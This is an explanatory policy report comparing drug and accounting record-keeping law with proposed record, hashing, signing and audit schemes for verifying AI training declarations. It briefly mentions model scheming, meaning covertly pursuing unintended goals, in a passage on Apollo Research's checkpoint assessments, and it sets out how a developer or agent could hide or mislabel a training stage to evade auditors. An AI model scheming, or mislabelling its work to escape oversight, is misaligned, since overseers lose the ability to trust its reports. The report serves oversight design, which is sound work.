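The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it harder for executives to blame false accounts on their staff. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, involving managers or employees with a significant role in financial controls. The SEC can bring civil cases over false certifications. Section 906 requires a shorter certification of each report that contains financial statements, and executives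 who certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements face criminal penalties.

The same Act created 18 U.S.C. 1519, which makes it a crime to alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Congress wrote it after staff at Arthur Andersen shredded Enron documents. The obstruction law of the time clearly covered people who persuaded others to destroy documents, but not always those who destroyed them themselves. Section 1519 also covers people who act with an investigation in mind before one has begun. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover a fisherman who had undersized fish thrown overboard, because the only objects it protects are those used to record or preserve information.

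| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-law misdemeanour | A prohibited act, such as selling an adulterated drug or refusing access to records | 1 year |
| Drug-law felony | The same, with intent to defraud or mislead, or after an earlier conviction | 3 years |
| False statement, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | A knowing and wilful false statement that matters to a federal agency's work | usually 5 years |
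| False certification, section 906 | An executive certified a report knowing that it did not meet the requirements | 10 years, or 20 if wilful |
| Falsifying a record, 18 U.S.C. 1519 | A knowing falsification, meant to obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years |

None of these offences requires proof of harm. Suppose an analyst deletes a failing test result and the company sells the batch. To prove harm, prosecutors would have to show that the tablets were defective and that they, rather than the patient's existing illness, caused an injury. This would be difficult because the patient has swallowed the tablets and the test result is gone. To prove a crime under section 1519, prosecutors need evidence of the deletion, perhaps from an audit trail, and of the analyst's intent. The adulteration rule gives the FDA a similar advantage.

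Intent can still be hard to prove. An analyst who changed a number to avoid an argument with a supervisor may not have thought about the FDA at all. In false-certification cases, prosecutors have to show what the executive knew. Five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth pleaded guilty over its accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law.

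### Do the penalties deter?

To deter a company that weighs costs against benefits, a penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be larger than the gain from the fraud. If about a third of frauds come to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain. If only one in ten did, it would have to be more than ten times the gain.

Managers may care more about their own careers than about a fine the company pays. In *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) tracked 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false accounts between 1978 and 2006. Of these, 93 per cent had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement action, and 28 per cent faced criminal charges. These figures cover only people who were caught.

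The best evidence for drug plants is what companies did after a penalty. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained years of letters between the FDA and Sun Pharma about a factory in Halol, India. This is not the plant where investigators found thousands of deleted test results in 2013. In September 2014, inspectors at Halol found water dripping into buckets in a sterile area and no procedures to prevent contamination of sterile drugs. Sun reported more than 120 fixes by February 2015. The FDA sent a warning letter in December 2015, and Sun pledged $218 million for improvements.

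Inspectors found new problems in 2016 and 2018. In December 2018 they noted that Sun had corrected earlier problems, but a year later the FDA was alarmed enough to hold an urgent call with the company. In 2019 inspectors also found that employees could edit microbiological test results without oversight. The FDA banned the factory's drugs in December 2022. When inspectors returned in June 2025, they found nearly the same failings as in 2014.

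A warning letter, and later an import ban, failed to reform Sun's Halol plant. But most of the problems there were poor hygiene and maintenance, so the case is weaker evidence of whether penalties make companies honest. Sun may also have lacked the skill to fix the factory, as one senior FDA employee feared.

Other companies did better. ProPublica later published outcomes for 17 companies whose factories the FDA had banned since 2013 while exempting some of their products. By August 2025, the FDA had lifted the bans on seven of them, including Ipca. Wockhardt's factories were still banned, and in July 2025 the company announced that it would stop making generics for the American market. A ban can therefore protect patients even if the company never reforms. Punishing a company for violations at one plant can also lead it to hide evidence at another, as Wockhardt's deletion of its trial data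 suggests.

We can't tell from these cases how much falsification the penalties prevent. The FDA punishes the plants where it finds the worst problems and then watches them closely, so a repeat violation could mean that the penalty failed or that inspectors looked harder. A good study would compare similar plants with and without penalties and also look for changes at their competitors, but such evidence is hard to find.

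*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. However, they more often changed real business decisions to improve their reported profits, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Stricter rules may therefore have shifted some of the manipulation into business decisions, which auditors have less reason to challenge. Much of this conduct is legal, so the study is only indirect evidence about fraud. It also compares the periods before and after the Act, and the Enron scandal and Andersen's collapse might have made managers more cautious even without a new law.

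### Drugs from banned factories

An import ban does not always keep a factory's drugs out of the country. In 2025, ProPublica revealed that since 2013 the FDA had granted exemptions for drugs made at more than 20 banned foreign factories, nearly all in India. The exemptions covered at least 150 drugs or ingredients. The number of different medicines is smaller, because this total counts a product once for each factory with an exemption for it and counts tablets and injections of the same drug separately.

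In 2022, inspectors found that workers at one Intas Pharmaceuticals plant had destroyed testing records, pouring acid on some of them. At a second Intas plant, inspectors reported that staff "routinely manipulated" records to hide particles in the drugs. The FDA banned both plants in 2023 but granted them more than 50 exemptions at the same time. Intas says it never shipped some of the exempted drugs, because the FDA found other suppliers.

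At Halol, the FDA exempted more than a dozen drugs, and five were still exempt two and a half years later. One was vecuronium bromide, a muscle relaxant used in surgery. Sun had recalled 135,000 vials of it in 2019 because of glass particles.

The FDA says it granted the exemptions to prevent shortages, evaluated them thoroughly, and required extra testing, with third-party oversight, before the drugs left the factory. One former official involved in the decisions thought these safeguards made the chance of a bad drug "tiny". Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for most of this period, called the exemptions a practical approach and said the alternative might have been a completely unknown manufacturer.

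The fear of shortages was justified, since more than 200 critical medicines were in short supply by 2010, partly because FDA enforcement had shut some production lines at foreign plants. But the safeguards relied heavily on the companies, some of which the FDA had banned partly because their test results were unreliable. An outside consultant helps only if the company provides honest samples and records. The FDA could have tested the drugs itself but did not do so routinely, which Woodcock attributed to cost. The European Union requires drugs from India and China to pass quality checks on its own territory.

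Without that testing, nobody can say how much harm the exemptions caused. ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, including reports of about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. The drugs may not have caused any of these, since patients taking cancer or epilepsy medicines are often already seriously ill. The FDA did not search the complaints for patterns among exempted drugs.

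The FDA also told few people about the exemptions. A 2012 law required yearly reports to Congress on how the agency was handling shortages, but it first mentioned the exemptions in 2024, in one footnote, according to ProPublica. Senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand demanded a full list in September 2025. The following month, they proposed that the FDA notify hospitals about exemptions and test more generic drugs itself, ProPublica reports.

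A regulator can't easily ban a supplier whose products people need. If a ban would leave hospitals without a medicine, the company can expect the regulator to soften it, so the threat deters much less. Fines, charges against individual managers and delays to new products avoid this problem because the existing supply can continue. The FDA could have delayed new products more often. It approved more than 250 generic drugs from Sun after the late 2000s, while the company's violations accumulated. Woodcock said the agency knew which factories performed poorly but feared lawsuits if it refused new products because of past behaviour. By the time the FDA banned Sun's Halol factory, it was relying on the factory for cancer drugs.

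## What would these rules require of a training run's records?

A regulator can punish a developer for a false training record only if the regulator has specified what the record must contain. Drug law specifies the contents of manufacturing records in detail, and most of its requirements have a fairly close equivalent in AI training. AI researchers have proposed some of these equivalents, and the others are inferences from the drug rules.

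### ALCOA for training logs

To make a training record attributable, a developer would log every job under the name of whoever launched it and ban shared accounts, as the FDA does for laboratory software that can change data.

To be legible, a training run's record should list every value the program actually used, because an examiner can't tell what "default" meant in a settings file once somebody has changed the default. The developer would also have to keep software that can open its old logs and checkpoints. The legibility requirement is an inference from the drug rules, as are the ones below for original and accurate records.

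A contemporaneous record would require the training system to write entries while the job runs. *Know Your Model (KYM)* (Roszel, Hilger and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which developers found filling in fact sheets about their models slow and had trouble remembering the details. The paper's 20 proposed guidelines would require developers to keep records complete enough to replicate a model's results.

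The original record of a training run is its raw logs, not a summary. A chart of average scores may not show that a run crashed and restarted with different settings. For agentic reinforcement learning, the original record is the full text of each attempt, including every command, every tool output and the score.

Accuracy is the hardest attribute to ensure, as it is in a drug laboratory. The system can copy settings directly from the running program and take timestamps from a clock the training team can't change, but an engineer could still give the job a misleading label.

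The more specific drug controls also carry over.

| Drug control | Equivalent for AI training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered blank forms, reconciled afterwards | The scheduler numbers every job, and someone accounts for every number | Inference |
| Interrupted tests stay in the record with a reason | Crashed, stopped and discarded runs stay in the record with a reason | Inference |
| Independent system administrator | Staff outside the training team control the logs, clocks and deletions | Inference |
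| Comparison of actual and theoretical yield | Someone compares the processor-hours in the job records with the hours the machines ran | Inference |
| Second-person review | An engineer who did not work on the job reviews its record | Inference |
| Records sufficient to reconstruct a batch | Records sufficient to replicate the model | Roszel and colleagues |

Job numbers are useful because the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, numbers every job it handles, including those an engineer might later want to omit from the records. If it issued 10,000 numbers, the developer should be able to produce 10,000 records. This check wouldn't reveal a job run on machines outside the scheduler's control, so the comparison of processor-hours is also needed.

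Discarded runs need to be recorded as carefully as trial injections. The record should list every later job that used a checkpoint from a discarded run, to expose a developer that built on a run it claimed to have discarded.

Drug manufacturers must write down their procedure in advance and justify any departure from it. This rule does not carry over well to AI training, because researchers are often still searching for the procedure. *SciCheck* therefore concludes that a record-keeping system can't require them to settle it in advance. A developer could instead record each change and the reason for it when it happens, without prior approval.

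### One job, field by field

Suppose the developer of the office assistant kept an honest record of job 6203, the agentic stage that it left out of its declaration.

| Field | Entry | What should agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 9 March, 02:14, to 11 March, 17:40 | The scheduler's list and the machines' usage logs |
| Launched by | Coding agent, session 318, acting for a named engineer | Login records and the agent's own log |
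| Starting checkpoint | Fingerprint of the last fine-tuning checkpoint | The saved checkpoint |
| Code | Fingerprint of the training program and its settings | The code repository |
| Data | Fingerprint of a list of 2,000 office tasks | The task files |
| Task environments | Virtual machine with a browser, office software and a command line | Start-up logs from the sandboxes |
| Reward code | Fingerprint of a program that scores a finished file 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails | The saved program and the scores |
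| Attempts | 32,000 (16 per task), of which 1,150 ran out of time | The number of sandbox sessions and saved transcripts |
| Checkpoints | One every 10 steps; job 6240 started from step 60 | Job 6240's record |
| Changes | At step 25, the engineer raised the time limit from 20 to 30 minutes because long tasks were failing | The settings before and after |
| Reviewer | Named engineer from another team, 12 March, with a list of the files opened | File-access logs |

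Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on existing examples needs no reward code, sandboxes or attempts. To pass off job 6203 as fine-tuning, the developer would have to write "none" in all three fields, and each entry would be a specific false statement. It would also have to explain why the sandboxes ran 32,000 sessions over those three days. A declaration that only listed the stages would let the developer stay vague.

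The mixed method is harder to detect. If the model attempts tasks in one job and then learns from its successful attempts in another, "none" can be an accurate entry for reward code in the second job's record. The data field should therefore also include how the developer obtained the examples and, if a model wrote them, which job produced them.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes six kinds of training claim that a developer can record: the data, the code, the software environment, the main settings, the hardware, and the run's times, logs and outputs. Reward code could fall under code, but the list has no separate place for task environments or the number of attempts, which are the fields a tools-only rule would need most.

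### What a hash proves

The fingerprints in job 6203's record are cryptographic hashes. A hash function calculates a short number from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 function gives a 32-byte number. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. An examiner who has only the hash of a huge log can later check whether the log the developer hands over is the same one.

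*AcroMELD* (2026) describes a project that used hashes this way while training a model to reconstruct fillable PDF forms. Each run's identity ties together the data index, pretrained checkpoint, settings and code. Every new checkpoint also carries these values, so swapping in different data later would cause a mismatch.

A hash that stays on the developer's computers offers little protection, because the developer can change the file and calculate a new hash. The developer has to give the hash to someone else, which is called a commitment. At the end of each day, the developer could hash every job record and send the hashes to a regulator, which would note when they arrived. If the regulator later asked for job 6203, the developer would hand over the record, and the regulator would hash it and compare the result with the hash it had received earlier.

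The developer can use a Merkle tree to send a single hash for the whole set. The developer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. For 10,000 records this takes 14 rounds. To prove later that job 6203 was in the set, the developer needs only the record and 14 other hashes. *SciCheck* stores one such hash for each pass through the training data and keeps only the checkpoints it later selects for checking.

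A commitment doesn't reveal the record, so a developer can make one without giving away trade secrets. But a very short entry is easy to guess. If the only possible entries are "fine-tuning" and "reinforcement learning", anyone can hash both and see which matches. The developer should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and disclose the number only when it discloses the entry.

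Commitments would have exposed some of the tricks drug companies used. The Ipca analysts who set back a computer's clock couldn't have changed the time on a regulator's receipt. The workers at Ranbaxy who backdated forms the day before an inspection would have had no hashes from the earlier dates.

*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests that developers commit to hashes of their datasets in an append-only log before training starts. Developers don't know at that point how the run will turn out, so they can't choose the entry to suit the result.

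However, a commitment can't show that the first entry was true. If an engineer writes "supervised fine-tuning" for job 6203 and the system hashes the record immediately, the unaltered record will always match its hash, even if the job was something else. BF Borgers could have committed to its copied working papers on the day it made them, and a later check would have confirmed that nobody had altered them. *AcroMELD* acknowledges that its design does not make an experiment correct.

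A commitment also doesn't show that the set of records is complete, since the developer can leave a job out. The developer could also commit to a true and a false version of the same job and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, each job number needs a single fixed place in the tree. An empty place would then show that a record was missing.

### Systems that make signed records

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a separate platform, not the developer, keeps the training records. The name refers to an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a model. The developer uploads a starting model, a dataset and settings, and the platform does the training. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment and signs the result with a key the developer doesn't have. Anyone with the platform's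 public key can check the signature.

Making the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. That is about 3 per cent of the shortest runs and under 0.2 per cent of the longest. But these were tiny jobs on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Larger files take longer to hash, and Gan and Ghodsi (2025) warn in *Sentry* that hashing can add significant overhead for the largest models and datasets. They moved the work onto graphics processors, which made it orders of magnitude faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. Even at an assumed one gigabyte a second, a 60-gigabyte checkpoint would take a minute to hash.

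Vandendriessche and colleagues consider several kinds of attack, including tampering with the inputs, the training process and the finished files. The platform detects changes made to files after training. It would not detect a harmful dataset in the right format, and an attacker who stole the signing key could forge records.

The platform doesn't let developers run their own code, so that they can't interfere with the record. It accepts only approved workflows, which so far cover simple classification and regression tasks. No developer of large language models could work under that restriction. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor, might eventually allow more freedom.

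The developer of the office assistant could also get around such a platform without attacking it. It could do the agentic training on its own machines, upload the result as its starting model, and run a short fine-tuning job. The platform would sign an accurate record of that job, which would include the starting model's hash but nothing about how the developer made that model. Vandendriessche and colleagues list linked records that cover a model's full history as future work.

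Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate" that checks records when a model enters a trusted system. It examines the signed claims, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. If evidence is missing, the gate can quarantine the model until someone supplies it. This resembles how the FDA treats companies that withhold records, and it would give developers a reason to keep complete ones.

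But the gate protects an organisation from dangerous files made by others, such as a model that runs hidden code when it is opened. The threat model includes forged records, but not specifically a developer that signs a false account of its own training. A valid signature on job 6203 would show who claimed the job was fine-tuning. The paper is also a four-page position statement, and its measurements of delay and staff time are only planned.

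Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer is dishonest and controls the code, data and storage. Their system records every update to the weights in a signed chain. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the data used, and the system re-runs a small share of the updates as a check. With 1 per cent of updates checked, training a model of about 2 billion parameters took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. A 19 per cent slowdown would add about nine days to the larger Olmo 3 model's 47-day training run, but Liu and Sharma tested their system on only two processors at a time.

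The practical version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's machine, and assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. The experiments covered only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, much of the data is the model's own output, so a hash of the data would not by itself identify the sandbox or reward code used.

### When an AI agent launches the job

The launch entry for job 6203 names both a coding agent and an engineer, where many systems would record only one. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), when an agent acts for a user, the log often looks the same as if the user had acted directly. An examiner then can't tell which of the two did the work, which is the same problem shared logins cause. The paper recommends credentials that identify both the agent and the person who authorised it.

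The chain can be longer. The engineer might ask one agent to make the assistant better at spreadsheets, and that agent might pass the work to a second one, which writes the reward code and starts the job. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which the log shows what the second agent did but not that the first one had started the task. It proposes measuring the share of actions for which an examiner can recover the whole chain. If an examiner could trace 9,400 of 10,000 training jobs back to a person, the score would be 94 per cent, and the examiner might look at the other 600 first.

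*SARC* (2026) would require every log entry to identify who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, and under whose authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each running copy of an agent needs its own lasting identity, because a developer may run many identical copies at once. It also suggests assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that nobody has to work out afterwards who made the decisive choice.

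Drug regulators have begun to deal with this problem too. In April 2026 the FDA sent a Michigan manufacturer a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that the company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records, apparently without reviewing them. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) explains that a company may use AI to draft documents but must review the drafts.

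The Linux kernel project has a similar rule in its *AI Coding Assistants* policy. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A person must review the code, sign it and take full responsibility for it. Contributors should also add a line naming the agent and its model version.

An AI developer could adopt both parts of the kernel's rule by naming the agent as the author and a person as the signatory. That would settle who is responsible, but a signature doesn't show that the person checked anything. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined 121 documents about four coding agents, including the vendors' terms and the controls on the platforms where the agents work. They found no record in the documented workflow showing whether a user had done the checks the terms required. One vendor, Cursor, describes a product that can approve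 code changes itself when it rates the risk below a set threshold, but Cursor's terms leave the user responsible for evaluating the output.

Farrag and Saber studied only what vendors publish and didn't examine what programmers do, so some reviewers may be very careful. Still, an examiner of job 6203 would learn more from a log of the files the reviewer opened than from a name and a date. Agents also make intent harder to judge. If an agent wrongly labels the job "fine-tuning" and a tired engineer signs the record without reading it, the entry is false, though perhaps nobody meant to deceive.

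### Would this smother research?

Researchers start many training runs and abandon most of them. If every experiment needed the paperwork of a commercial drug batch, their work would slow down, and some researchers would probably move their experiments to machines where nobody kept records.

Most of the burden would be storage and staff time. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 jobs, the reviews would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If each job left ten checkpoints of 60 gigabytes, keeping them all would take 6 million gigabytes. The hashes of those 100,000 checkpoints would fit in 3.2 megabytes, but a deleted checkpoint can't be recovered from its hash.

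The FDA faced a similar complaint about experimental drugs. Its 1978 manufacturing rules covered drugs still in development, although the FDA had written many of the requirements for large, repeated commercial batches. *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Investigational New Drugs* (2008) exempted most drugs in phase 1 trials from part 211. These trials are the first tests in people and generally involve no more than 80 participants. The FDA reasoned that some requirements, such as fully validated manufacturing processes, made little sense at that stage.

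One supporter argued that most products never get past clinical trials, so the burden of full compliance in phase 1 far outweighs the benefit. Opponents feared for the volunteers' safety and warned that a poorly documented drug would make the trial's results meaningless. The FDA replied that the adulteration law still applied and that it would continue to review each application. It could also stop a trial, seize the drug or seek a court order against its production.

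The exemption removed much less record-keeping than it might seem. The companion guidance, *CGMP for Phase 1 Investigational Drugs* (2008), recommends that manufacturers keep enough records to replicate the process, and that they explain any abandoned batches and any changes between batches. It also recommends keeping all test results and, where possible, samples from each batch. In a very small operation, the person who makes the drug may also approve it, but the FDA strongly recommends that another qualified person review the records periodically.

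The FDA's *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications* lists what companies can generally leave out of their application for a first trial in people, including proof that the test methods are valid, a final dosage form and an established shelf life. The FDA therefore relaxes its demands for a settled process and a finished product, but still expects an account of what the company did. A similar approach would suit AI, because a regulator checking a declaration needs to know what happened in training, even if the method was experimental.

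Deciding where the lighter rules should end is harder. According to FindLaw's text of the regulation, a drug loses the exemption once it is available for a phase 2 or phase 3 trial or is lawfully on the market. After that, even a batch for a new phase 1 trial must meet the full rules.

A regulator could exempt AI training runs that use little computing power, but that might exempt agentic training, the stage it was looking for, which can use as little computing power as it did in the Rufus-Air recipe. The regulator could instead apply the full rules only when a developer releases a model to the public. Models used only inside the company would then not be subject to them, and by the time of a release it would be too late to make contemporaneous records of the earlier runs.

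A better rule might require an automatic record of every run, including failed experiments, that lists the job number, the hashes, the reward code and the number of attempts. More demanding requirements, such as second-person review and long-term storage of raw logs, would apply only to runs whose checkpoints or outputs went into a model the developer used or released. If 300 of the 10,000 jobs met that test, the reviews would take 50 hours. The developer would have to keep the raw logs from the other runs for perhaps a year, in case one of those runs turned out to matter.

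Drug companies are also unsure which products will succeed. One commenter told the FDA that sponsors couldn't know in phase 1 whether a drug would advance, so most would follow the full rules anyway. The FDA left that choice to them. But a phase 1 batch is used up in the trial, whereas a developer can copy an experimental checkpoint into a product years later. The FDA also reviews an application before each phase 1 trial and can stop the trial if the information is inadequate. An AI regulator without those powers would take a bigger risk by exempting early experiments.

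## Could an auditor detect a false training declaration?

Suppose the developer of the office assistant falsely declares job 6203 as supervised fine-tuning and rewrites its own records to match. An auditor who reads only those records will probably believe the declaration. To expose the false declaration, the auditor needs evidence that the developer did not make and cannot easily alter. AI training has no single equivalent of a bank's confirmation or a retained tablet, so the auditor would have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. With good access, the auditor would probably catch a careless developer, but a careful one could still hide a small stage of training.

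According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to check both that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and that there are no undeclared uses. Financial auditors do much the same when they test the entries in a ledger and then run completeness tests for missing ones.

### Computing bills and chip usage

A cloud company charges for machine time, so it has its own record of what each customer used. If the developer rented its machines, the auditor could write to the cloud company directly, as it would to a bank.

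If job 6203 ran on 16 machines with eight processors each, it would have used about 8,100 processor-hours over its 63 hours. The bill wouldn't show what the processors were doing, but it might also include charges for sandboxes, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't need. The job made 32,000 attempts, so if each took ten minutes, an average of about 85 sandboxes were running at once. The developer might answer that it was only testing the assistant, which also requires sandboxes. The auditor could then ask to see the test results.

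An auditor would learn less from the total amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. After a verifier checks the register, the data centre tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This suits a ban on very large training runs. The larger Olmo 3 model took at most about 1.16 million processor-hours to pretrain, and job 6203 would add only 0.7 per cent to that. If the bills and the register agree only to within 1 per cent, the check could miss the hidden job. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so it would not cover a job that ran on 128 processors and ended within three days.

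If a developer owns its data centre, there is no cloud company that could contradict its declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest power meters and devices that intercept the data passing between chips, some of which could be added to existing hardware. But many of the technologies they discuss don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart expect a verifier would struggle to tell one kind of chip activity from another by power use alone if the operator was trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code might make it feasible to tell them apart.

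*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report the computing, data and training techniques used to develop a model without revealing its weights. A trustworthy report of the training technique would settle the question about job 6203. But the paper lists tampering and leaks of private information as open problems, and new chips take years to reach data centres.

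### Checkpoints and the finished model

Checkpoints are the closest thing in AI training to retained drug samples, because an auditor can run new tests on them long afterward. An auditor could test the agent skills of the checkpoint that job 6203 started from and of the one that job 6240 took from job 6203. A sudden improvement, like the one in the first agent stage of the Rufus-Air recipe, would be a good reason to ask what happened in between.

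Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes a similar procedure in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). An assessor would pick two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, then ask the developer for only the training data between them. For job 6203, that data would be a list of tasks and the model's attempts at them. To maintain the false claim that the job was fine-tuning, the developer would have to produce worked examples that it never used.

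The developer holds the checkpoints, so it could give the auditor the wrong one. If it had sent a regulator each checkpoint's hash on the day the checkpoint was saved, the auditor would notice the substitution. Without those hashes, the auditor has to rely on the developer to choose and label the checkpoint being tested.

An auditor can obtain the finished model more easily than the training records, but can learn less from it about how the developer trained it, since fine-tuning on agents' transcripts can also produce a capable agent. Suppose that 80 per cent of models with agentic training pass a test of persistence at long tasks, and 30 per cent of models trained only to imitate transcripts also pass. If the developer declared imitation only, and the auditor initially put the chance of a false declaration at 5 per cent, a pass should raise that estimate to about 12 per cent. That might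 justify a closer look at the records, but not an accusation.

Apollo Research adds that a problem visible partway through training may no longer be visible by the end. It is concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and says it is very uncertain how often the signs would disappear. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The point about timing still applies to a training declaration, because later stages of training can hide traces of earlier ones.

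### Staff

An auditor can start interviewing staff without any new technology. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, but they can't say how effective these would be because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart consider both methods likely to work. Accounting offers some support for their view, since employees exposed more of the large American frauds than auditors did.

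For job 6203, those who might know that the declaration is false include the engineer, the reviewer, the people who wrote the 2,000 tasks and whoever ran the sandboxes. Suppose ten people know and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one comes forward is about 40 per cent. If only three know, it is 14 per cent. Colleagues with the same loyalties and stock options don't decide independently, so the real chance could be lower.

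AI agents may weaken this source of evidence. A coding agent launched job 6203, and agents could also have written the tasks and the reward code. As a developer automates more of its research, fewer people need to know what a job was for. The agents' logs would then matter more, but the developer controls those too.

Interviews can help even if nobody volunteers anything. An auditor could ask several engineers separately who wrote the reward code, or show one of them the cloud company's list of sandbox sessions. Engineers might find such specific questions harder to evade, as Ipca's microbiologist did.

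### Re-running part of the training

An auditor who doubts the records can also repeat part of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes an early version of this check for language models. The developer hands over the training data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains the earlier one on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the later one.

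The two results won't be identical, because small variations in the hardware change the weights slightly. The test therefore allows for some error:

error = distance between the auditor's result and the developer's ÷ average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint

If the auditor's and developer's runs both moved the weights by 10 units and finished 0.2 units apart, the error is 2 per cent of the average distance moved, which might be within the normal variation. If the auditor's run moved 8 units, the developer's moved 10, and they finished 6 units apart, the error is 67 per cent. The developer would then have to explain what else it did in that segment.

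Re-running everything would be too expensive. A government that did so for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. Choi and colleagues therefore added a cheaper test, based on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For each example, they calculate

memorisation = average loss on text the model never trained on − loss on this example

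where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. In an honest record, memorisation jumps at the checkpoint right after the model saw the example and then gradually fades. If the developer lists data that it didn't use, the jump is missing.

When the auditor tests 1 per cent of the data in each segment, these less demanding checks use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, excluding any re-running. Choi and colleagues' main training run had 18 segments, so re-running one would add 5.6 per cent.

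The researchers ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that was small by 2023 standards, and simulated several kinds of cheating. In one, they secretly added code from GitHub, equal to 5 per cent of the data, to a single segment. The memorisation test missed it, because an auditor can't test for data that nobody has disclosed. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it exposed the difference. Joining the record of one training run to the end of another also left a visible jump. The method would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments, and the researchers don't claim it can withstand every attack.

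The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training data during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance. An auditor therefore couldn't use it to confirm an honest record of job 6203, but it might still expose the false one. If the developer calls the job fine-tuning, it has to supply examples that would take the model from the job's first checkpoint to its last. If the developer leaves the job out, the next stage begins from weights that no declared stage produced. Both checks are inferences from the method, which Choi and colleagues tested only on pretraining. Researchers have also forged training histories for small models under looser rules.

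Computing time is less of an obstacle here than for pretraining. Repeating a stage the size of job 6203 would take about 8,100 processor-hours, while the 1.3 per cent check on a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's would take about 15,000. An auditor interested only in agentic training could re-run small fine-tuning stages in full and segments of the larger ones. But if the developer had used the mixed method, in which a model learns by imitating its own successful attempts, the re-run would match, so the auditor would have to ask where the examples came from.

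Later papers clarify the practical obstacles. The auditor needs suitable hardware and a place to use it where the developer's data and weights won't leak. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", at least between rival countries. Baker and colleagues still list detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. The *Training Witnesses* system has since re-run samples of updates for larger models, but its experiments also covered only pretraining.

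For a declared agentic stage, an auditor could take a sample of the saved attempts, run the saved reward code on the finished files, and check that the scores match the recorded ones. That would test whether the record was accurate, but it wouldn't find a stage the developer had left out.

### Where the comparison may fail

A drug factory makes the same tablet repeatedly, so an inspector can compare a suspicious batch with the batches made before and after it. A developer may train only a few major models a year, each by a different recipe, so an auditor will often not know what a normal run looks like. But auditors can examine a few large items much more closely than thousands of small ones, and PCAOB rules allow them to test every item in such cases. Each major run also contains many jobs and checkpoints that an auditor can compare with each other. Close testing and comparisons within a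 run solve much of the problem, although the auditor would still need to know the field well.

The lack of an agreed line between agentic and other training is more serious. A tablet with 93 per cent of the labelled ingredient fails a limit of 95 per cent. No such limit defines "fine-tuning", so a developer could defend a misleading label as a difference of opinion. A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by asking for facts instead of labels, such as whether the model used tools and whether its score changed its weights. Accountants also argue about categories, and WorldCom hid billions of dollars of ordinary expenses by recording them as investments. But accountants can appeal to detailed standards, while an AI regulator would first have to write one for the mixed method.

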